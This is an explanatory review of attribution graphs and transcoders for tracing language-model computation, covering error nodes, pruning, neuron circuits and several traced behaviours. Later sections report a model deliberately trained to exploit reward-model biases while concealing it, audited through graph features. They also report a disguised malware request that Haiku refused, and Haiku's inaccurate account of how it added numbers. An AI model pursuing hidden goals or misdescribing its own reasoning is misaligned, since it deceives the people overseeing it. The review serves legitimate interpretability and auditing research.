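Cross-Layer TopK had the best scores, but 38% of the influence in its graphs still came from error nodes. Its advantage over the other designs was modest, with all four replacement scores between 0.57 and 0.62.

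JumpReLU had by far the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gave influence more readable paths through the graph. A transcoder can thus raise its replacement score by activating more features, but its graph then has more nodes to read. The fairest comparison is therefore between Cross-Layer TopK and Per-Layer TopK, which both activate 360 features per token.

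#### Where the errors are

The average error hides large differences between layers. With Per-Layer TopK, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. The graphs therefore probably have their largest gaps in the middle of the model, between the layers that process individual words and those that select the output.

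Cross-Layer TopK addresses this by moving features to the layers where they are most useful. It activated 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, and on average fewer than one in the last layer. This reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but increased the error in each of the last nine layers. The middle layers remained the hardest to reproduce, so the uneven distribution of features was only a small part of the problem.

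#### How much larger dictionaries would help

Zhuo and colleagues also trained Cross-Layer TopK with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. These reductions are relative, so an 11% reduction would take the unexplained variance from 27% to about 24%.

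At this rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, or roughly 90 million features for this model. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which covered only a fourfold range of sizes. Halving the variance by activating more features would take about 200 times as many, or over 70,000 per token, which is too many for anyone to read in a graph. Larger dictionaries alone are therefore unlikely to remove most of the error at a practical size, unless a better design changes the trend.

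Training a cross-layer transcoder already takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours. The number of connections from features to later layers grows with the square of the number of layers, and Zhuo and colleagues write that the compute required kept them from training anything larger. No one seems to have published average scores for a frontier model.

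### Which figures can be compared

One model's higher score does not show that its graphs explain more than another's. GPT-2 and Llama score 0.8 and Qwen scores 0.617, but their transcoders have similar reconstruction errors, so something else must account for much of the gap. The models differ in number of layers, and the transcoders differ in dictionary size and number of active features.

The prompts differ as well. Zhuo and colleagues used only tokens that Qwen predicted correctly but with a probability below about 82%, that were rare in its training text, and that had not appeared earlier in the prompt. Draye and colleagues' example graph for GPT-2, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is for the simple prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. The share of error depends heavily on the kind of prompt, so an easier set of prompts could raise a model's average without any change to its transcoder.

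Smaller choices in the calculation also affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues averaged over several candidate output tokens, while Zhuo and colleagues used only the most likely one. The joint review added a special token to the start of each GPT-2 prompt and left it out of the attribution, because GPT-2's unusually large activity on the first token distorted the results.

Comparisons between transcoder designs are much more reliable when the model and prompts stay the same. Comparisons within each study suggest that cross-layer transcoders give higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, and that the way a transcoder chooses its active features has a smaller effect. Error nodes supplied roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the influence in the cross-layer graphs that these studies scored. The prompts were mostly short and typical of the transcoders' training text.

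### What pruning removes

Most of these averages describe graphs before pruning, which removes nodes that the transcoder did capture. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. At these settings, a graph typically keeps about one in ten of its nodes and about one in 500 of its edges.

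To measure the loss, researchers recalculate the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowered the completeness score by only 0.04. Going from 55 nodes to 27 lowered the score more than four times as much per node as going from 236 to 55. The default setting is a reasonable compromise for this prompt, but a graph of about 25 nodes leaves out more than 40% of the input to the important nodes.

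This is one fairly simple prompt. A behaviour with more parallel paths would probably lose more at the same number of nodes.

Researchers can use a transcoder with few active features, or one with many and then prune them. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues found that a mixture worked best. They estimate that the transcoder should activate about five to ten times as many features before pruning as the final graph will contain. Pruning can keep whichever features matter on a given prompt, whereas a very sparse transcoder has to leave out part of the computation on every prompt.

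The website Neuronpedia also shows completeness and replacement scores for the simplified graphs its users build, but these measure something different. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), an earlier version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, they count only influence through features the user has grouped. A readable feature outside the groups lowers the score, as an error node does. A low score for a simplified graph may therefore mean only that the user grouped few features.

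### Tracing neurons instead of features

A graph made from the model's own neurons needs no error nodes, because the neurons produce the MLP layer's exact output. It also needs no trained dictionary. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic and that a behaviour involves too many of them for a graph to be useful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, who also developed ADAG, tested the second part of this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, the next verb after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does", not "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They fixed the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for each prompt, which let them calculate every neuron's contribution with a single backward pass.

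They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons left the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged. When they set only those 200 neurons to their average activity, the preference almost disappeared. The results are averages over four kinds of sentence, with 40 test pairs for each.

Arora and colleagues call the second measure "completeness", but it is different from the completeness score for attribution graphs. Its best possible value is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour.

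Earlier studies had suggested that neuron circuits were much larger than sparse autoencoder circuits. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because those studies used the MLP layer's outputs, which mix its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of calculating contributions closed the remaining gap.

The result covers a narrow part of the model's behaviour. All test sentences of a given kind have the same structure, so setting a neuron to its average preserves the information they share, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, but many more may contribute to steps that come before that choice, such as predicting a verb at all.

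#### Neurons compared with transcoders

The evidence doesn't show whether neurons are better or worse than cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures. But the researchers kept only neurons whose activity was above a threshold and set the rest to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues object that this didn't test the complete set of neurons, which would have no reconstruction error. However, they measured neurons against sparse autoencoders, and compared their results with cross-layer transcoders only through case studies.

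One of these case studies was the Dallas prompt, adapted for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the steps in Haiku's graph, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

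In another test, on 50 questions about state capitals, the researchers changed the activity of a single neuron that responds to the word "is" in sentences about capitals. In more than half of the cases, this made the model answer with the name of the state instead of its capital. Some individual neurons therefore have a clear role, though many do not.

#### The cost in readability

A neuron graph contains no error nodes, so its completeness and replacement scores would be 1 on every prompt, even if nobody understood any of its neurons. The scores are useful for transcoder graphs only because features are usually easier to understand than neurons, so influence through a feature is at least likely to be interpretable.

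In the Dallas example, the researchers assigned a role to only 23 of the 257 neurons, or about 9%. Some of those 23 have descriptions that fit their roles loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is associated with words ending in "un". Someone who saw only the descriptions might not have guessed what either neuron was doing on this prompt.

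Unlike error nodes, the other 234 neurons have inputs, so a reader can follow a path through a neuron without knowing what it means, and may find something interpretable further along. But there are many paths to follow. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. They write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they later built ADAG to address this problem.

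## How the unexplained share changes with the kind of prompt

The average scores for transcoder graphs come from a narrow range of prompts. For the tests on 18L, Ameisen and colleagues used short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. Each passage stops just before a token that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Several of the published examples read like patents, such as one that ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Another example is dialogue that ends in "Good", where the next word is "luck".

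These conditions leave out much of what language models do. The prediction has to be correct, so the averages don't cover mistakes, which are often what people most want to explain. The confidence limit removes many memorised phrases. Zhuo and colleagues also used only rare tokens that were new to the prompt, which excludes most copying as well as common words such as "the" and "of".

The test prompts also resemble the text used to train the transcoders. The transcoder for 18L was trained only on pretraining text, and the Pile is this kind of text. Zhuo and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of five parts pretraining text, two parts step-by-step reasoning and one part instruction-following, and drew their test prompts from the same mixture. They give one average for each transcoder design, so their results would not show even a large difference between ordinary text and instructions.

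An average also doesn't show how much individual prompts vary. The best average replacement score, 0.617 over 100 prompts, could mean that nearly every graph scores about 0.6, or that 80 graphs score 0.75 and are fairly complete while the other 20 score less than 0.1 and leave almost everything unexplained.

This variation matters more when samples are small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 30 random prompts to compare a model's own neurons with transcoders. When 10 to 100 units were active, one published set of transcoders, Gemma Scope, had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. If scores for individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 30 prompts would have a margin of error of about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for 100 prompts and 0.02 for 260. Comparisons between designs are more precise when every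 design gets the same prompts.

### The prompts used in development

Ameisen and colleagues developed their techniques on a different set of prompts, which they wrote to exercise basic abilities. The set includes prompts about Michael Jordan's sport, the currency that is to Europe as the peso is to Mexico, the next multiple of seven after 35, the opposite of "hot", 5 + 3, two acronyms and two short pieces of Python code. Most of these prompts are a single line with one obvious answer.

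The researchers saw these prompts while making design choices, so the method may work better on them than on new prompts. The prompts are also much tidier than most of what people type into a chatbot. The "telephone" example, for which 18L's cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61, comes from this set, not from the random passages. Its full text is "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from patent office letters.

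### A scrambled request

The most striking failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe involves a request for malicious software, disguised by scrambling some of the words and mixing upper and lower case. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. The graph shows the last part of the process, in which features related to refusal were active at the start of the assistant's turn. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

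The graph therefore leaves open several explanations for the refusal. Haiku may have decoded the request and classified it as harmful, responded to one or two legible words, or responded to the strange spelling itself. The difference matters because a model that responds only to strange spelling might comply with a harmful request disguised in another way.

Ameisen and colleagues think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Training uses a limited number of features to reduce the average error over a large body of text. A feature for one particular scrambling of a word would almost never be active, so it would reduce that average far less than a feature for a common word. Scrambling also tends to break words into unusual tokens, which the model has to piece together in its early layers. The MLP layers still process these tokens, and the error nodes contain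 whatever part of their output the features fail to reproduce.

Missing features may not be the only cause. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a function that differs from the one the MLP layers compute, and so be inaccurate on unfamiliar input. A larger dictionary would help with missing features but not necessarily with this problem. Training on more varied text, including disguised requests, could help with both.

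The chat format is a less likely explanation, because the training data for Haiku's transcoder included text used to fine-tune the model. Refusals can sometimes be explained. When the researchers looked at which features generally feed into Haiku's "harmful requests" features, they found features for specific categories of harm.

This is a single example, and Ameisen and colleagues give no score for it. Without the plain version of the same request for comparison, we can't tell how much of the error came from the scrambling. A better test would scramble each of many requests by increasing amounts and measure how the error nodes' share changes.

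Graphs made of neurons don't have this problem, because they have no error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used them to study a prompt designed to make Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, express distress. The graph contained neurons related to apology and distress. But the researchers had used another language model to pick out neurons that fitted those descriptions, so the result doesn't show how much of the whole graph a person could understand.

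### Facts, languages and code

To find out which kinds of prompt are hardest to trace, researchers would need to compare them using the same model and transcoder. Most of the available evidence comes from other kinds of comparison.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states come closest to comparing common and obscure facts. Most states worked well as the starting point of a swap, but they could rarely make Gemma-2-2B answer with the capital of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. They suggest that the model gives these capitals a low probability to begin with. Their success rate was also much lower on painters than on authors, and they could not tell whether the graphs, the transcoder or their way of grouping features was responsible. These results measure how easily an intervention redirects an answer, which may depend on how well the model knows the fact as well as on the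 share of error nodes.

The development prompts include Michael Jordan's sport in both English and French, but one pair can't establish a general difference between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) draws graphs for multilingual models and keeps the features responsible for 80% of the effect on the output. That 80% is a pruning setting, so it would be the same even for a language the transcoder handled badly. Comparing languages would require the share of influence that comes from error nodes before pruning.

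Some difficulties with other languages come from the tools for reading a graph. Birardi and Paulo's method uses a list of 87 English function words, such as "is" and "of", to work out which features promote an upcoming word. They found that this approach did not transfer cleanly to French, so a French graph could be harder to label automatically even if it had no more error nodes than an English one.

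Most research on code does not aim to measure the unexplained share. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs from Gemma-2-2B-IT to predict whether code written by a language model is correct. It skips prompts of more than 550 characters, or roughly a dozen lines of code, and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph. Good predictions would show only that the graphs contain information about correctness, since a classifier can use patterns that no person understands.

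### Text with images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* compares per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-it trained on text alone with ones trained on a mixture of text and images. The transcoders trained on the mixture left less variance unexplained in every layer, with the largest difference in the middle of the model. The researchers suggest that visual information makes the model's activity easier to explain.

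However, they tested each version on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how the text-only transcoder would perform on images, or whether a prompt with an image has fewer error nodes than one without.

Unexplained variance may also be lower for the mixture because of how it is calculated, which is the squared error divided by the total variance of the MLP layer's output. Suppose the output on text has a variance of 10 and the transcoder's squared error is 3, so 30% is unexplained. Image tokens might have the same variance and error but a different average output. If the difference between the two averages adds 5 to the total variance of the mixture, the unexplained share falls to 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, even though the transcoder is no more accurate on either text or images.

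Graphs for images are hard to interpret even apart from their error nodes. The researchers often found many nearly identical visual features active in the same graph. To label a feature active on an image, they used maps of where the vision encoder was attending, but these sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture. For a graph of a sea otter photograph, they had to collect another 30 pictures of sea otters to be more certain what some features did. In visual arithmetic, they struggled to distinguish features that help compute the answer from those that only represent it.

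### Correct and incorrect reasoning

The standard test prompts leave out wrong answers, but *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) compares correct and incorrect reasoning steps. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out its working on arithmetic expressions, true-or-false logic expressions and school maths word problems. They then drew a graph for each step and summarised it with measurements such as the number of active features, the density of connections and the spread of influence.

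A classifier used these measurements to predict which steps were wrong. The table gives its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Steps tested | Best method without graphs | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, best result from training on another task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 69.6% |
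| Logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 57.0% |

The graphs of wrong steps differed from those of correct ones, but the differences depended on the task, so a single pattern is unlikely to identify bad reasoning across tasks. A classifier trained on word problems scored 45.8% on logic, slightly worse than guessing.

The two groups also overlapped heavily. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. Some of this gap may come from the labels. For arithmetic and logic, Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which a larger language model and an automatic check agreed, but the word problems had no automatic check.

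The highlighted measurements are of features and the connections between them, not the share of influence from error nodes, so the result doesn't show that more of the computation is unexplained when a model makes a mistake.

A graph of a mistake can also be informative. When asked to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they describe the approach as a proof of concept.

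### Whether a low score means a useless graph

Researchers can learn something from a graph even when most of its influence is unexplained. The human-made diagram for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B has a replacement score of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for Birardi and Paulo's much larger automatic version. Yet the human-made diagram did almost as well in their swaps, succeeding in 38 of 49, while the automatic version succeeded in 40.

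Ungrouped features also lower these scores, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that error nodes carried the other 70%. The result still shows that a few well-chosen features can be enough to identify a step that matters.

Amplifying the most influential features without considering what they stood for worked much less well. In Birardi and Paulo's test, this changed the answer to "Austin" for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though these features carried more influence than those in the automatic groups. The test covers only one well-understood prompt, for which the researchers already knew the intermediate step.

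Average reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how clear the features for a particular behaviour will be. Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku to illustrate addition because its features showed clearer patterns than 18L's, even though Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the average error. 18L had similar groups of features, but they were less precise. It also answered 98.6% of the addition problems correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku, so the difference in clarity may come from the models rather than their transcoders.

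The position of the error nodes can matter more than their total share. In the graph of the scrambled request, they covered the words a reader would need to understand to explain the refusal. The same amount of error spread over many nodes of less importance might have left the main path readable.

A high score doesn't guarantee insight either. When Haiku completes a sentence by repeating the name "Sally" from earlier in the text, the graph has direct edges from features for the earlier name to the output. Paths this short leave few places for error to enter, so the graph could score well, but it doesn't show why Haiku chose that name.

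## Behaviours that have been traced successfully

In a few published cases, researchers have followed a readable path most of the way from the prompt to the output, then changed the model's answer by intervening on that path. These cases are the best evidence that attribution graphs can explain something about a language model. Most come from the two Anthropic papers of March 2025, and later studies have repeated or extended several of them in open models.

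### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin" features and also raise the probability of "Austin" directly.

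The researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku's answer was no longer a capital. Haiku therefore handles the place and the kind of answer separately, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

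The California features used in the swap that changed Haiku's answer to "Sacramento" came from a graph of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in places that are not US states required stronger activation, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a mechanism for state capitals.

The graph also has direct positive edges from the Dallas features to "Austin", so Haiku uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how much each contributes. The swap can't show this either, because strongly activated California features could override a shortcut that normally contributes a lot. It is also unclear why the graph contains a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

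The same two steps appear in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that it activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, again with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The mechanism is therefore not limited to Haiku or to one transcoder.

The finding also holds for other states and for countries. Patel and colleagues used 100 questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and found that step in 97 of them. Strengthening the features for the state or country made the correct answer more likely even on questions Gemma had got wrong. Finding the right intermediate step in a graph therefore doesn't explain why the model succeeds on one question and fails on another.

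### Adding 36 and 59

When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed separate paths for estimating the sum and finding its last digit, whereas people usually add from right to left and carry the 1. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. A path of intermediate precision also contributes.

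Some of these features respond to a combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, much like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Before anything has combined the two numbers, the input to a feature is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. If f(x, y) is this input for the sum x + y, measured relative to the feature's threshold, then:

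f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that detects sums equal to 5 would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two sums have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals add up the same four amounts, one for each number in its position. Since that total would be positive, the input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 would also have to be positive, and the feature would wrongly be active for at least one of them. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in general in a single step.

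Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku output 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answer 98 has the right tens digit, and its last digit is what the model would get if it added 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give the last digit of 6 + 6, making the answer 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise taking this reading of the digits "with a grain of salt". The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not its new value.

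The lookup feature for 6 plus 9 also works outside explicit arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku predicts the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They do not explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

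Haiku's account of its method was wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt. In this case, the graph provided information that nobody could have got by asking the model. However, other researchers dispute whether language models represent addition with lookup tables.

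### Michael Jordan's sport

The small research model 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving it a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the attribution graph. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts at Jordan's name and leads to features for basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

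Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the output but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from the parallel paths in the graph. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Michael Jordan path also had a large effect. Lindsey and colleagues report the same pair of paths in Haiku.

The graph shows less about how 18L recognises Jordan. It traces how a fact about him reaches the output, but not how the model retrieves that fact. The "Michael Jordan" supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with some polysemantic features. Ameisen and colleagues write that a complex set of mechanisms seems to bring together information about Jordan at this point, and their diagram reduces these mechanisms to one box.

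### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to select a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Features for the sound of "grab it" promoted the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which in turn promoted the final word.

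The researchers then suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also drew a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. It showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, so the planned word had influenced the wording that led up to it. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit".

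The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into Haiku on a random sample of 25 poems to test whether this worked more widely. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, sometimes giving up the rhyme to do so. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the researchers may have counted near matches.

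The injections show that Haiku can usually use a plan inserted at the line break, but not how often it makes one itself. Half of the poems had no planned-word features, and the injections don't settle whether Haiku had no plan in those poems or had one that the transcoder missed.

#### Planning in models of different sizes

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if they find evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

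Their simplest tasks require the model to look just one word ahead:

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Planned word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| *a* or *an* | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| *is* or *are* | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| *el* or *la* (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

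All five models were usually right when the answer was "a", which is much more common in English. The two smallest never chose "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

In the graphs, features for the planned word, such as "accountant", promoted the correct article, partly through features for saying "a" or "an". On prompts the models got right, setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts they got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made "an" more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct answer was "a", and multiplying random features didn't improve performance. Smaller models thus seem to default to "a" and to need a plan mainly when the correct article is "an".

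The planning features accounted for only a small share of the influence in these graphs. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest comes from features that lead the model to produce an article next but don't affect whether it is "a" or "an". A path can therefore determine which of two answers the model gives while accounting for little of the graph's total influence.

For a longer-range test, the researchers generated 985 first lines of couplets and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs showed features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

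The researchers found little backward planning. They took second lines the model had written with and without an intervention that pushed it towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the model fill it in while they pushed it towards that rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written under the intervention led up to that rhyme no better than the originals did. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", for which some features promoted the final word slightly early.

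#### A test without transcoders

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method and found both kinds of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which included Qwen-3 models and ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the model's internal activity at the end of first lines with each rhyme. They then added the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token. This usually switched the model to the other rhyme about as reliably as it rhymed without the intervention.

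In a test for backward planning, the model was given only the second line of a rhyming couplet, with the last word deleted, and had to fill in the gap. Even without the first line, it produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led up to that rhyme. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely ending even for someone who hasn't seen the line before.

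Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement about Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when it filled in the last word, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so their test would detect the effect of even a short phrase leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed some, so their interventions may have left part of the original plan in place.

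This makes it risky to conclude from an attribution graph that a model did not plan. The results don't show what happened in Haiku's poems without visible plans, but they make it more plausible that the transcoder missed some plans.

### A model with a hidden goal

Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, which scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on text about a fictional study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and not to disclose that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases that had appeared only in the text.

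Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the biases described in the study. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all of them, whatever their subject, when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. Training had apparently linked the hidden goal to the assistant role.

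The researchers then traced three biased answers and suppressed the features related to the biases. One of the answers, to a question about law schools, could end with advice either to call the emergency number 9-1-1 or to vote:

| Biased behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
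| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The percentages for 9-1-1 and voting come from 50 samples, so they are approximate, but the changes are too large to be due to chance. For the extra verse, the graph shows the bias features combining with features for poetry to promote "And", the first word of the addition. The graph doesn't explain why the verse still appeared about 12% of the time.

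The chocolate answer came mostly through a different path, in which features for ordinary cooking subjects, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" directly. The path from the bias features was weak. Lindsey and colleagues think that training on this bias had "hardwired" chocolate into anything to do with recipes. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, so a weak path can be decisive when another answer is nearly as likely. The model had also been trained on the advice to vote, but that advice disappeared completely when the bias features were suppressed, so direct training doesn't always produce a strong separate path.

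This case is encouraging for people who want to audit models with graphs, but the researchers knew the hidden goal before they looked for it. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to recognise the importance of one feature among 10 million.

### Comparing years and finding clause boundaries

GPT-2's ability to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year provides an unusual check on attribution graphs, because researchers had already studied it by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. In 2025, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the same behaviour using a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features.

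Goodfire drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. It then measured how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible answer for about 100 different starting years. Many of the features were relevant to the task, but few of them made a general comparison:

- One strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90.
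- One was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.
- One affected the answer only when the starting year was 11.
- One promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task usually requires.

In ordinary text, the feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". GPT-2 may treat odd and even as another such pair.

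A collection of narrow rules could produce the right answers, but this explanation differs from the one in the 2023 study. Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts might remove irrelevant features and reveal something closer to the earlier account. Goodfire measured each feature's direct contribution to the output but didn't intervene on the features, so its analysis can't show which account is closer to what GPT-2 does. The graph quickly revealed parts of the mechanism but was less successful at showing the general rule.

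The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues briefly describes Hanna and Mueller's work on grammar in Llama 3.2 1B. The ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", which makes "the file" the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The graphs contained features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and intervening on them changed how Llama continued the fragment.

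### What the successful cases have in common

Most of these cases have a short prompt, an answer decided by a single token, and familiar concepts. The graphs don't explain how the model chooses which earlier tokens to attend to, but the most interesting step in these cases usually happens elsewhere. These traits all hold less strictly than they first appear to.

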